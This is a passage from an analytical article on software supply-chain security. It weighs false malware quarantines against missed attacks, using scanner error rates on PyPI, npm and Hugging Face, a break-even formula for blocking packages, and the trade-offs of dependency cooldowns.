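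A false quarantine also pushes people toward riskier workarounds. During the stylus outage, developers swapped solutions in a thread that vandot had opened under the title *NPM stylus package contained malicious code and was removed from the registry*. One suggested telling the installer to use npm's placeholder in place of the real package, which is safe if stylus was installed as a dependency of another package and nothing actually uses it. Another suggested installing version 0.64.0 straight from the project's GitHub page. Nobody in the thread could yet know that stylus was safe, and one participant was unsure whether npm had made a mistake or the authors "are compromised". If the advisory had been right, the second workaround would have put the malware back.

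The advisories on `guardrails-ai` and `mistralai` recommended a similar workaround. Averlon's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* tells users to install `mistralai` from its repository at a version known to be good while PyPI has the project blocked. In these cases, the maintainers knew which release was bad and had named a clean one. A developer who takes a workaround from a forum has no such assurance. Checkmarx points out that the stylus outage gave attackers a chance to offer poisoned "workarounds", though it had no confirmed reports of anyone trying. A company can make developers less likely to use forum workarounds by deciding in advance who may approve an installation from outside the registry. It can also remove the exception once the package is back, since the project may otherwise keep using an unusual source for years.

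The third harm is that people stop believing warnings. If the furniture company's developers had followed the `supabase` advisory exactly, they would have spent the evening of 4 June using borrowed computers to replace every password and key on their machines, then learned that GitHub had withdrawn the advisory before they finished. The next warning might be about an attack like the one on LiteLLM, where the attackers were testing stolen credentials within hours, but those developers would have a good reason to wait. Nobody appears to have measured how many people react this way after a false malware alarm. The effect is probably strongest for the most drastic warnings, because they take the most work to follow.

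## How accurate are the scanners that raise the alarm?

Many malware warnings start with a scanner, a program that checks new components for signs of malicious code. How often the warnings are wrong depends partly on the scanner's false positive rate, the share of safe components it flags by mistake. It depends just as much on the base rate, the share of examined components that are harmful. Almost everything on a registry is safe, so even a scanner that rarely makes mistakes can raise more false alarms than true ones.

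The most useful figures for PyPI come from *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at SAP, EURECOM and the security firm Endor Labs. They tested a machine-learning detector on 91,949 releases uploaded to PyPI over 37 days in spring 2025. Only 216 were malicious, about one in 425. The detector scores each release using clues such as which sensitive functions its code calls, and whoever runs it decides how high a score sets off an alarm.

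| False positive rate allowed | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Malicious releases missed, of 216 | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.9 | 2.1 | 139 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 124 | 53% |
| 1% | 21 | 4.9 | 36 | 19% |
| 10% | 247 | 5.3 | 20 | 2% |
| 30% | 743 | 5.6 | 8 | 0.8% |

The number of false alarms follows almost directly from the volume of releases. PyPI received about 2,500 releases a day in this period, nearly all harmless, so a 10% false-positive rate means roughly 250 false alarms a day and a 0.1% rate means two or three. Fewer than six releases a day were malicious. Raising the rate from 1% to 10% caught 16 more malicious releases in 37 days but added more than 8,000 false alarms.

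The share of alarms that are correct depends only on the base rate *b*, the share *d* of malware that the scanner catches, and the false positive rate *f*.

share of alarms that are right = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a scanner caught all the malware on PyPI and had a false positive rate of 1%. With a base rate of 0.235%, about 19% of its alarms would be correct (0.00235 ÷ (0.00235 + 0.00998)). If half the releases were malicious, 99% of its alarms would be correct.

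Laboratory results call for caution because researchers often test detectors on collections that are about half malware. Montaruli and colleagues first tested their detector on 3,190 malicious and 3,368 harmless packages, where it caught 95% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate. At the same setting on real uploads from late 2024, it caught 69% of the malware, and 17% of its alarms were correct. Retraining it on those uploads raised the detection rate to 83% in a 2025 test.

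Even the live figures probably overstate the scanners' accuracy, because the researchers could count a missed threat only if someone eventually found it. They took their labels from the PyPI and OpenSSF malware databases and checked their detectors' own alarms by hand. Some malware stays hidden for much longer than a study lasts, so researchers count it as harmless. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until researchers discovered it in November 2024, after 37,100 downloads.

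### A company's own packages

Montaruli and colleagues also tested the detector for a large multinational software company, on 584 Python packages that the company used in its products. Those packages had 1,596 releases during the same 37 days, or about 43 a day. At the 10% setting, the detector raised 46 false alarms, or 1.24 a day, which a security engineer could check in a few minutes. Even the 30% setting produced 3.5 a day.

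A company examines far fewer releases than PyPI does, so it can accept a false positive rate that would overwhelm PyPI. If the furniture company used 60 packages that released updates at the same pace, it would get about one false alarm every eight days at the 10% setting.

The detector also wrongly flagged 2.9% of the company's releases, though its setting allowed 10%. This may be because the researchers had trained it partly on well-ranked packages as examples of harmless ones, and a large company mostly uses such packages.

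The company test couldn't show how much malware the detector would have caught, though, because nobody attacked any of the 584 packages during those weeks and all the alarms were false. The researchers chose the 10% setting because it had caught 91% of the malware across PyPI, but most malware there comes in new projects. A company is more likely to be hit by a bad release of an established package, as with LiteLLM, and a detector that has learned to treat established packages as harmless might do worse at catching one.

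### Why PyPI dropped its own scanner

PyPI tried scanning uploads itself in 2020, and its administrators switched the system off two years later. For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed two people who had built or run the system. Both thought its false alarms made it nearly worthless, although they still considered the experiment valuable.

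Vu and colleagues tested a scanner that read only the file that can run code during installation and looked for four suspicious patterns, such as code that starts another program. They ran it on 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 chosen at random. It flagged 59% of the malicious packages, 33% of the popular ones and 15% of the random ones. Popular packages were probably flagged more often than random ones because they contain much more code. When the scanner checked every Python file for the same patterns, it flagged 86% of the malicious packages but also 94% of the popular ones.

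Requiring more matches before raising an alarm didn't help. No malicious package had more than three matches in its installation file, while one harmless package had 45, so a threshold above three would have missed all the malware and still flagged that harmless package. Two other tools in the study were no better, and one of them, Bandit4Mal, flagged popular packages more often than malicious ones.

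PyPI had about 20,000 new releases a week at the time. If the scanner had flagged 15% of them, administrators would have had 3,000 alarms a week, or 50 hours of work at a minute each. They were willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, and they already spent all of that time removing about 20 malicious packages a week.

The administrators therefore wanted almost no false alarms. They considered even a 0.01% rate too high, because they had no spare time to deal with the two false alarms a week it would produce. Vu and colleagues put the limit for a useful scanner at 0.001%, or one false alarm every five weeks, and lower still for a scanner that holds back uploads until it has checked them. The administrators worried much less about missed threats, since many malicious packages had almost no downloads apart from automatic copies.

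PyPI came to rely on outside researchers, who run their own scanners, filter out the false alarms and report the rest. Security companies do this partly for the publicity. The arrangement spares PyPI the tedious work, but it protects users only if the researchers check their findings before publishing, which Amazon failed to do with the FastAPI report.

Montaruli and colleagues argue that their detector would fit the old 20-minute budget, because 2.2 false alarms a day take about 15 minutes a week. They leave out the true alarms, which would add 17 minutes, although PyPI already receives reports about some of the same packages. The budget is also out of date, because it was based on volunteers' time and PyPI now has a full-time safety employee. At the 1% setting, which catches almost twice as much malware, all the alarms would take about three hours a week. These estimates allow one minute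 per alarm, but a raw alarm may take longer because nobody has investigated it first.

### Other detectors, and how they age

Another detector did somewhat better on live uploads. *MALGUARD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) monitored 64,348 newly uploaded PyPI packages over about five weeks and flagged 144, of which 113 were malicious. The 31 false alarms were 25 test demonstrations and six pranks. Flagging them was reasonable, since they had been deliberately written to behave oddly. The false positive rate was about 0.05%, but the study had no independent count of the malware the detector missed.

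Gao and colleagues also checked how quickly detectors go out of date. They trained several on malicious packages from 2021 and 2022 and tested them on later ones. One caught 80% of the malware from the period it was trained on and 53% from 2024. Another, which uses a language model, dropped from 91% to 71%. A published error rate therefore applies only to a particular period, and a scanner that nobody retrains will probably miss more malware each year.

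Attackers can also disguise malware to make it harder to recognize. When Montaruli and colleagues disguised their malicious test packages, the share caught by their best detector fell from 95% to 24%. Adding disguised packages to its training raised the share to 87%. But on real uploads from late 2024, the extra training improved detection by only about one percentage point, because few attackers were using those disguises.

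### Unreliable labels

All these figures depend on knowing which packages are malicious, but the reference collections that researchers use contain many mistakes. For *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered npm package versions that academic collections and security advisories listed as malware. After removing duplicates and 1,502 of npm's own harmless placeholders, they had 7,787 versions.

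Three experts with doctorates in software supply-chain security then reviewed every version. They kept a version as malicious only if at least two agreed that it did something recognizably harmful, and they rejected 1,367, or 17.6%. Including the placeholders, almost a third of the distinct entries the researchers had collected contained no malware that the experts could recognize.

The experts may also have been wrong about some packages. The whole review took about 287 expert-hours, or around 44 seconds per expert per version. They worked that fast by using two scanners, GuardDog and OSSGadget, to find the sensitive parts of the code and judging only those parts. They could have missed malware elsewhere in a package, so 1,367 is better read as the number of flagged packages not confirmed as malicious than as the number of harmless ones.

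Bad labels distort a scanner's score. When a harmless package is labeled as malware, a scanner that correctly ignores it is counted as missing a threat, and one that flags it is counted as correct. A detector trained on the same labels also learns to treat some ordinary code as malware.

After cleaning the labels, Guo and colleagues tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious versions and 7,288 popular packages that they assumed were harmless. Each tool caught between 44% and 99% of the malware, and between 50% and nearly 100% of its alarms were correct. GuardDog had the best combined score among the conventional tools, but the experts had used it to locate the suspicious code, which may have favored it. In the Python test by Montaruli and colleagues, GuardDog caught only 7% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate.

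The good scores also come from a collection in which almost half the packages are malicious. Suppose a tool catches 95% of the malware there and 95% of its alarms are right, which makes its false positive rate about 4.4%. At PyPI's base rate of malware, fewer than one in 20 of its alarms would be right. It might do better in practice, because scanners tend to flag popular packages more often than ordinary ones, but most of its alarms would still be false.

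### Scanners for model files

The same problem affects model hubs, where malware seems to be even rarer. JFrog (2025) examined the models that Hugging Face had marked unsafe because of pickle scanning and concluded that more than 96% were harmless. It blamed many of the false alarms on a rule that flagged any use of `getattr`, a common Python function that looks up part of an object by name. It also counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month.

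JFrog had a commercial reason to publish this. It was announcing that its scanner would appear alongside the others on Hugging Face, and it promised that the scanner would eliminate 96% of the false alarms. JFrog presumably used that scanner to decide which models were harmless, so the figure depends on the scanner's accuracy.

An independent test found that JFrog's scanner made similar mistakes. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) uploaded harmless and harmful files to Hugging Face. Two of the harmless files were Keras models with a Lambda layer whose code did nothing. JFrog's scanner marked both "Unsafe" and described the code as malicious. Protect AI's scanner marked them "Suspicious", a milder and more accurate label. JFrog's scanner was right about the two harmless files without a Lambda layer.

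Four harmless files are far too few to give an error rate, and JFrog may have improved its scanner since. The test does show that the scanner had not solved the problem. JFrog's documentation is more cautious than its announcement. Its *Detecting Malicious AI Models* reports that some models Hugging Face marks "Dangerous" are harmless, and some malicious models have no such mark.

Hugging Face shows visitors the most severe label that any of its scanners gives a file. This catches threats that only one scanner recognizes, but it also combines the scanners' false alarms. If four scanners each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, and their mistakes were unrelated, the combined label would be wrong for almost 4% of harmless files. The label also missed attacks in the test by Digregorio and colleagues. They uploaded six files that attacked the software loading them, and two were labeled "Safe",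 although none of the scanners supported their format. In a survey by the same team, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models felt more comfortable loading one from a hub with scanners.

The best evidence on how rare malicious models are comes from ModelShield, the system that caught the fake Qwen2 model by loading it and monitoring its behavior. Ali and Case used it to examine 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between late March and early May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600. Four other scanners caught 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of the 41. The one that caught 56% was PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses for its own pickle warnings.

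Those percentages make ModelShield look perfect because the list of 41 contains only what ModelShield had found. Ali and Case therefore ran the four other scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked every alarm by hand. At least one scanner flagged 565 models, of which only eight were malicious, so 98.6% were harmless. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. This supports JFrog's 96% figure without relying on JFrog's scanner, although combining alarms from four tools gives a worse result than one careful tool would.

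The base rate also depends on what counts as malicious. Ali and Case describe two of the 41 models as real-world malware. The others ran code that a model shouldn't run, but many may have been tests or demonstrations. If only those two count, the base rate on Hugging Face was about one in 50,000, and a scanner with a false positive rate of 0.1% would have raised more than 50 false alarms for each real attack.

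### The allowlist and its competitors

Most model scanners search for functions on a list of dangerous ones. PickleBall, an academic tool, instead analyzes the library that a model was made for to identify the functions such a model needs, then blocks all others when someone loads the file. Ali and Case compared it with other tools on a collection of 252 harmless and 84 malicious models that PickleBall's developers had published.

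| Tool | Harmless models flagged or blocked, of 252 | Malicious models missed, of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 51 | 0 |
| PickleScan | 16 | 5 |
| ModelScan | 16 | 9 |
| ModelAudit | 91 | 2 |
| Fickling | 252 | 82 |
| DynaHug | 252 | 0 |
| ModelShield | 0 | 37 |

PickleBall blocked all the malicious models, but it also failed to load 20% of the harmless ones, which is a false quarantine for anyone trying to use them. For example, an older model needed a function under an outdated name. A company that uses five models could expect about one not to load. That is tolerable if a developer can approve the exception, but a hub couldn't impose the same rule on two million models.

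DynaHug flagged everything because its developers had trained it on models that generate text, so it classed every other type of model as abnormal. Fickling did even worse because it also missed nearly all the malicious models, although it caught 33 of the 41 in the larger study. Ali and Case found that Fickling couldn't open many of the files in this collection. A scanner's error rate can therefore vary greatly from one set of files to another.

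Of the 37 models ModelShield missed, 24 did nothing harmful. One had been mislabeled and contained no attack, and the other 23 ran harmless code, such as printing a message. Leaving those out, ModelShield caught 47 of 60, or 78%. Of the 13 remaining misses, nine needed software that the test machine lacked, and four were too broken to run. A system that monitors behavior will always miss code that stays inactive during monitoring, so Ali and Case recommend using it with scanners that read the file.

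The two could work in sequence, with ModelShield examining only the models that a fast scanner flags. In the sample of 10,000 models, ModelShield would have loaded 565, which takes about three hours on one machine, and cleared nearly all the false alarms. It would also have cleared three malicious models, so a clean result from the slower check doesn't prove that the first alarm was wrong.

### How often reviewers clear a quarantined project

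Human review ought to remove many of these errors before anyone blocks a component. PyPI reported in late 2024 that its administrators had quarantined about 140 projects since August, and that all but one had been deleted. Even the restored project had broken a rule by containing obfuscated code, which its owner fixed after PyPI got in touch.

There seems to be no newer count of the projects PyPI's administrators have cleared. PyPI's 2025 figures cover malware reports and response times, but not this count. The number of cleared projects has certainly grown, since PyPI reopened LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning in 2026. But both had been compromised, so they don't help estimate how often PyPI quarantines a project whose releases are all safe.

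The figure of one clearance in 140 may understate PyPI's mistakes, because it includes only the decisions PyPI reversed, and an undiscovered mistake is counted as a correct deletion. PyPI would normally learn of a mistake only if the owner complained, and the owner of a small project may not notice that it has gone, or may give up. Mistakes can last a long time, as they did for the two harmless npm packages that stayed under a false accusation for 88 days.

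PyPI's reviewers also spend less than a minute on most cases. That is enough time to recognize a crude password stealer, and most malware on PyPI is crude, but working out that strange-looking code has an innocent purpose takes much longer. Administrators may also be inclined to agree with a researcher's report when it has already marked the suspicious lines.

The quarantine figures also leave out most removals. Socket reported about 900 removals in the months after mid-March 2024, many of them before quarantine was in use. An administrator who deletes a project outright has no chance to clear it.

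Also, 140 cases is a small number. If PyPI wrongly condemned one project in 50, it would still get through that many cases without a mistake about 6% of the time. So even if every mistake had come to light, the record would be compatible with an error rate of about 2%. At that rate, 2,000 removals would include 40 harmless projects.

The npm review by Guo and colleagues is the closest thing to an audit, but its 17.6% isn't npm's error rate. The versions it reviewed came from several academic collections as well as from advisories, and researchers probably made some of the mistakes when they compiled those collections. An advisory may also have listed unaffected versions of a compromised package.

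PyPI could measure its own error rate by having outside experts recheck a random sample of the projects it has removed. Guo and colleagues recovered 4,547 removed npm versions from mirrors that had kept copies, so the files are often still available. At the speed their experts worked, three people could check 300 projects in about 11 hours of combined work, and they could spend much longer on the doubtful ones.

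## How much evidence should a quarantine require?

An administrator with a doubtful report can leave the component available until better evidence arrives, or block it now and risk needlessly breaking other people's software. The better choice depends on how likely the report is to be right and how much harm each mistake would do.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that the component is harmful, *M* the loss from leaving a harmful component available during the review, and *F* the loss from blocking a safe one. Leaving the component up costs *M* if it is harmful and nothing if it is safe, so the expected loss is *p* × *M*. Blocking it costs *F* if it is safe, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Blocking is the better choice when

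*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a missed threat and a false quarantine are equally harmful, the administrator should block when the report is more likely right than wrong. If a missed threat is 99 times as harmful, a 1% chance that the report is right is enough.

For a raw scanner alarm, *p* is the share of such alarms that are correct, which can be very low even for a good scanner. *M* includes only harm that a block could still prevent, since a block can't recover passwords already stolen. *F* covers failed builds, time spent investigating, and any lasting damage to the project's reputation.

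An administrator needs less evidence for a short, reversible block than for deletion because a block makes *F* smaller. If deleting a safe package would do as much damage as leaving a malicious one up, and hiding the safe package for an afternoon would do a tenth as much, the threshold is 50% for deletion and 9% for the block.

A registry that followed this rule would regularly quarantine projects that turned out to be safe. PyPI cleared only one of the roughly 140 projects it quarantined in late 2024. Perhaps nearly every report it received was obviously right or obviously wrong. If not, PyPI was probably waiting for more proof than it needed.

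### LiteLLM against stylus

People downloaded the poisoned March releases of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times in 2 hours 32 minutes, so each hour's delay in blocking them allowed about 47,000 malicious downloads. Stylus, a safe styling tool that npm removed by mistake in 2025, normally had about three million downloads a week, so each hour of the wrongful block caused up to 18,000 failed downloads.

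Comparing them requires an estimate of the time lost per download. Suppose a failed install wastes half an hour, and a theft takes 15 hours to clean up, about two working days of replacing passwords and rebuilding a machine. One malicious download then wastes as much time as 30 failed ones, and the threshold is 18,000 ÷ (18,000 + 30 × 47,000), or about 1.3%.

That calculation mixes two packages, but an administrator has to decide about one. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, according to PyPI. Blocking the whole project would stop all of them, while leaving it up would infect only the 780 that install the newest version, if that version is malicious. The threshold for LiteLLM is therefore 1,700 ÷ (1,700 + 30 × 780), or 6.8%.

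| Cost of one theft, in failed installs | Threshold, LiteLLM's thefts against stylus's outage | Threshold, LiteLLM alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 69% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 18% |
| 30 | 1.3% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 2.1% |

The table assumes that a wrongful block lasts as long as the malware would have stayed up, but the stylus outage lasted about 12 hours and the LiteLLM attack two and a half. Using the totals of 216,000 failed installs and 119,000 malicious ones raises the threshold from 1.3% to 5.7%. If npm had restored stylus within two hours, it would have been 1%. Administrators should therefore want more proof before blocking anything when restoration is slow.

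Download counts overstate the number of machines that installed a package, because some downloads come from mirrors and security scanners, and one build server may fetch the same package dozens of times a day. This probably inflates the malicious count more, since scanners fetch new releases quickly, and that would raise the threshold. If it inflated both counts equally, the threshold would stay the same.

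Companies with their own copies of stylus were much less affected, so the true *F* was well below 18,000 failed installs an hour.

The 15-hour figure is probably too low, because theft keeps causing damage after the block. Attackers use stolen publishing tokens to poison more packages, which is how they reached LiteLLM. After the November attack on Microsoft's `agent-framework`, Help Net Security reported StepSecurity's warning that replacing stored passwords doesn't cancel identity tokens the attackers already have. A single break-in to a customer database could do more damage than thousands of failed builds, so 100 to one may be more accurate than 30 to one.

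### Small packages and hospitals

A package's popularity has little effect on the threshold. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports about 41,000 weekly downloads for agent-framework, roughly 400 times fewer than for LiteLLM. If the same share of its users take the newest version, *M* and *F* are both 400 times smaller and the threshold is still 6.8%.

Popularity does affect how much reviewing time a case deserves. It also affects *p*, because most malware on PyPI arrives in new, unknown projects, so the same alarm is more likely to be right about one of them. A project uploaded this morning also has hardly any legitimate users to inconvenience, so an administrator can block it on slight suspicion.

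The exception is an obscure package with a few loyal users, which may stay blocked for weeks because nobody important complains. This happened with the two npm packages that remained falsely accused for 88 days. *F* per person was much higher for their users than for stylus users.

For a critical service, the calculation depends on what the component does. Suppose a hospital uses a model that moves brain scans showing a likely stroke to the front of the doctors' queue, and someone reports that the model has a backdoor. Switching it off would slow treatment for patients, but leaving it on could let the model miss strokes whenever the trigger appears. If the hospital judged these losses equal, it would need to think a backdoor more likely than not before switching the model off. If it had rehearsed a substitute that cut the loss from switching off to a tenth, such as an extra doctor who looks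 at every scan on arrival, a 9% chance of a backdoor would be enough.

If the report concerns code hidden in the model file, the hospital can instead cut the server's connection to the outside world, which prevents most theft while keeping the model running. If the report concerns a version newer than the one in use, the hospital only has to refuse the update, which has almost no downside.

### Acting on suspicion or waiting for proof

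GitHub publishes malware advisories without human review because, in a theft, "hours matter more than nuance". In the LiteLLM compromise, ten more minutes of review would have allowed about 7,800 more malicious downloads, and a review queue that took days would have been useless.

The opposing worry is that a registry's mistake affects everyone who uses the package at once. The furniture company's developers would notice and reverse a wrongful block of stylus in their own package store, but if npm wrongly blocks it, thousands of teams lose the package and none of them can overrule npm. Checkmarx concluded that people who report malware should check that their reports are correct and name the right scope.

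Both arguments are good, but they apply to different actions. GitHub's argument works for alerts but is much weaker for banning every package connected with an account, as happened with stylus.

Scanner settings need the same distinction. Montaruli and colleagues suggested that a company could accept a 10% false positive rate, which is sensible when an alarm only leads an engineer to review some code. On PyPI as a whole, about 2% of the alarms at that setting were correct, so a company that automatically blocked whole projects on such alarms would fall below LiteLLM's 6.8% threshold. The same applies to model hubs, where Ali and Case combined four scanners and found that eight of the 565 flagged models (1.4%) were malicious. That may justify a warning label, but it is weak evidence for disabling a model.

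### Making mistakes cheaper

The most useful improvement would be to block the suspect release instead of the whole project. Someone who asked for LiteLLM without naming a version would then get the previous release and might not notice the difference. Only people who needed the new release would lose anything, so *F* would be close to zero and a small suspicion would be enough to justify a quarantine.

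This works only if the registry also stops new uploads, as the agent-framework attack showed. Freezing uploads does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, since the owner can publish a few hours later.

Quarantining only recent uploads works only if older releases are trustworthy. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, so it could hide everything uploaded in the last 14 days and leave the rest available, with some confidence that the older files are unchanged.

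Before PyPI stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old, it measured the likely disruption. Only 56 of the 15,000 most popular projects had added a file for the newest Python version more than 14 days after a release. Registries could test quarantine rules the same way, by applying them to past releases and counting the safe ones they would have blocked.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) measured missed attacks and failed installs for a rule in pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages. The rule refuses a release that comes with weaker proof of its origin than earlier releases had. When it compared each release with the package's whole history, it refused all 17 malicious releases in one test set but also caused 16 failed installs of popular packages. When it compared only releases in the same line, such as 1.x, it refused 14 of the 17 and caused two failures.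 If a missed attack counts 30 times as much as a failed install, the narrower rule does worse on these counts. It may still be better in practice, because malicious releases are rare and a popular package that won't install fails for everyone who tries it.

Independent reports can raise *p* quickly. Suppose one release in 100,000 from established packages is malicious. Montaruli and colleagues' detector caught 83% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate, so an alarm is about 83 times as likely for a malicious release as for a safe one. After one alarm, the chance that the release is malicious is only 0.08%. A second, independent alarm raises it to about 6.5%, and a third to 85%. PyPI's 2024 proposal to quarantine after two trusted reports therefore looks about right for a project-wide block, particularly as trusted reporters are supposed to check their findings first.

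The multiplication works only if the reports are independent. Two scanners that both flag obfuscated code will both wrongly flag a harmless package that contains it. A GitHub advisory copied from OpenSSF's database repeats the original report, so an automatic rule should trace each report to its source before counting it.

GitHub's cap on batches of advisories guards against one error repeated many times, but not against a single false advisory about a popular package. A better limit would be based on the number of downloads affected. Blocking one package with three million weekly downloads would then need a person's approval, while blocking 300 new packages with no users would not. That person would have to be on call, because real attacks also hit popular packages.

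A review deadline keeps a quarantine from continuing just because everyone has forgotten it. If the deadline is missed, it would be safer to pass the case to a second reviewer and tell the owner why the block continues than to let the block lapse. Lifting unconfirmed blocks after a day is dangerous, since PyPI took longer than 24 hours on 8% of its malware reports in 2025, about 160 cases, and those may well include the hard ones.

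A quarantine also requires less evidence when appeals are faster, as the stylus figures showed. Registries could give owners of widely used packages a direct contact and publish the evidence behind a block so that outsiders can spot errors.

Users can reduce both losses themselves. A tested fallback lowers *F*, such as another package, a saved copy or a page where customers pick the chair part from pictures. Companies can lower *M* by building software in environments they delete after each job, using credentials that expire within an hour and blocking outgoing connections except to approved addresses, as Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommended in Help Net Security. Malware in such a build has little to steal and few places to send it, so the company can more safely wait for better evidence before blocking a package it depends on.

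### Cooldowns as a quarantine of everything new

A cooldown blocks every new release for a set time, with no evidence against any of them, so *p* in the rule above is the base rate of malicious releases. If one release in 100,000 is malicious and a theft wastes 15 hours of work, waiting is worthwhile only if it takes less than about half a second of work per release. An installer can meet that limit by silently choosing last week's version, which takes none of the user's time, but one that stops with an error can easily take up several minutes.

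*Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company gate that holds back new npm and PyPI releases for seven days. The gate refused 71 downloads in its first 12 days. The ones Jurković looked at were normal releases of common web-development tools. If each refusal took five minutes to handle, they would have taken up half an hour a day, a real but modest burden for a company with a lot to steal.

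The evidence on how long to wait comes mostly from past attacks. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, cites a review by William Woodruff, an early advocate of cooldowns, which found that eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week. Datadog calculates in *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) that a 12-hour wait would have stopped the attack on axios, a JavaScript package with over 100 million weekly downloads, because researchers found the malicious versions in about three hours. Tassio (2026), a doctoral student, studied detection times in GitHub's advisory database and recommends waiting eight days.

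These studies can include only attacks that somebody discovered. A cooldown does not stop malware that stays hidden for years, and Datadog expects patient attackers to delay their code until the usual cooldown ends. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* lists compromised build systems among the attacks a cooldown does little to stop. That seems too pessimistic, because TanStack's own pipeline built its malicious releases in May and someone noticed after about 20 minutes.

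Tools differ widely in what they do unless the user changes the settings.

| Tool | Default wait | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | 3 days | Proposes no ordinary update before then |
| pnpm 11 | 1 day | Often records an exception and installs anyway |
| npm | None | The user can set a number of days |
| pip, uv and Poetry (Python) | None | The user can set a period |
| Snyk's automatic upgrades | 21 days | The user can't change it |
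| VS Code extensions | 2 hours | Covers automatic updates only, and skips trusted publishers such as Microsoft |

JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours* confirms that npm's setting is off by default. Large companies can also set a waiting period in GitHub's new npm firewall, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026). Nesbitt found the feature still under discussion for Go and several other languages, and no discussion for Maven and Gradle, two tools for building Java software. None of these settings applies to a model file from Hugging Face, so the furniture company would have to enforce its own wait, for example by adopting a commit only when at least a week has passed since its own systems first recorded it.

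pnpm's one-day default is weaker than it looks. Its release notes explain that, with the built-in setting, a fresh install that picks a release less than a day old adds it to a list of exceptions and continues. An install from a lock file can still fail. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes builds that stopped because of `caniuse-lite`, a harmless list of browser features that gets a new version almost every day. The developers hadn't asked for it, since another package had brought it in. So the default can let a new release through on a developer's laptop and then break the company's build over the same kind of release.

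Before Dependabot had a default cooldown, few projects set one. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* found 135 adopters among 1,462 popular projects up to April 2026. Of the general delays they set, 64% were seven days. The choice may not have been very deliberate, because warnings from security checkers prompted many of the adoptions, and one checker, zizmor, flags anything under seven days. One project's cooldown had no effect because its configuration used `default` instead of `default-days`.

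### Security fixes

A cooldown also delays repairs. If LiteLLM's maintainers fixed a flaw that attackers were already exploiting, a company with a seven-day wait would stay exposed for an extra week. Dependabot's default cooldown therefore covers only ordinary updates, and security updates still open immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). For security updates, Dependabot also overrides the waits set in pnpm and Yarn, another JavaScript installer.

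The exemption depends on an advisory. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Trends*, notes that Dependabot, Renovate (a similar tool) and Hex, the installer for the Elixir language, can lift the cooldown when an advisory appears. If the maintainers release a fix and announce the flaw three days later, users with a cooldown will probably wait through those three days. Users who hear about the flaw some other way can override the cooldown by hand, and pip and uv let them do so for a single install.

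An attacker could also try to abuse the exemption by getting a false advisory published about the current, safe version, so that tools rush to install a malicious "fix". GitHub's human review of advisories about ordinary flaws makes this harder. Dropping that review would be unwise, though skipping it is reasonable for malware advisories.

A release's measured age can be misleading. For GitHub Actions, Dependabot measures age from the date of the code change, not the release date, so a change dated 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day wait. The person who makes a change can set its date. In June, the attacker who got into Microsoft's `durabletask` repository dated a malicious change to March 2020. A registry's own upload time is much harder to fake.

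### If everyone waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait to install new releases rely on others to install the malware first, get hacked and raise the alarm. It argues that if everyone waited a week, nobody would discover the attack during that week and the danger would just arrive a week later. It also notes that the protection is patchy, because a developer who runs `pip install litellm` outside the project with the cooldown setting still gets the newest version.

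In a forum thread of the same name, opened by carlana, Woodruff replied that people who wait rely mainly on security companies, which profit from finding malware quickly. Woodruff added that scanning firms, not victims, had detected the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM.

FutureSearch, the company that first reported the March malware in LiteLLM, found it because an engineer's machine crashed. But an OpenSSF scanner's report on one of the releases is timestamped 11:15 UTC, about 40 minutes before PyPI received its first report. The attack could be detected without the victims, though their reports may have been needed to get PyPI to act. In November, three security firms caught the agent-framework releases, the first of which was gone in half an hour.

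If everyone waited before installing new releases, crude password stealers would therefore probably still be discovered. Scanners might miss malware that activates only inside one particular company, or only after two weeks. Widespread cooldowns make that kind of malware more attractive to write, which strengthens the objection to universal waiting.

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* raises a different objection, that a blanket wait treats every new release as equally suspicious. Sonatype has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a service that quarantines only releases with unusual behavior. The two approaches can be combined, with a short wait for every release and a longer block for any that a scanner flags during that wait.

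*Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* proposes sharing the risk. Each project would receive a new release at an effectively random time within 14 days, so a few projects would try it early, and different ones each time. The sample formula multiplies 14 days by the square root of a random number, supposedly to favor early adoption. If the number is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the square root favors late adoption instead, and half the projects would wait longer than about ten days. If everyone who downloaded the March LiteLLM releases had followed that formula, about two of the 119,000 downloads would have happened before the quarantine. Without the square root, it would have been about 450.

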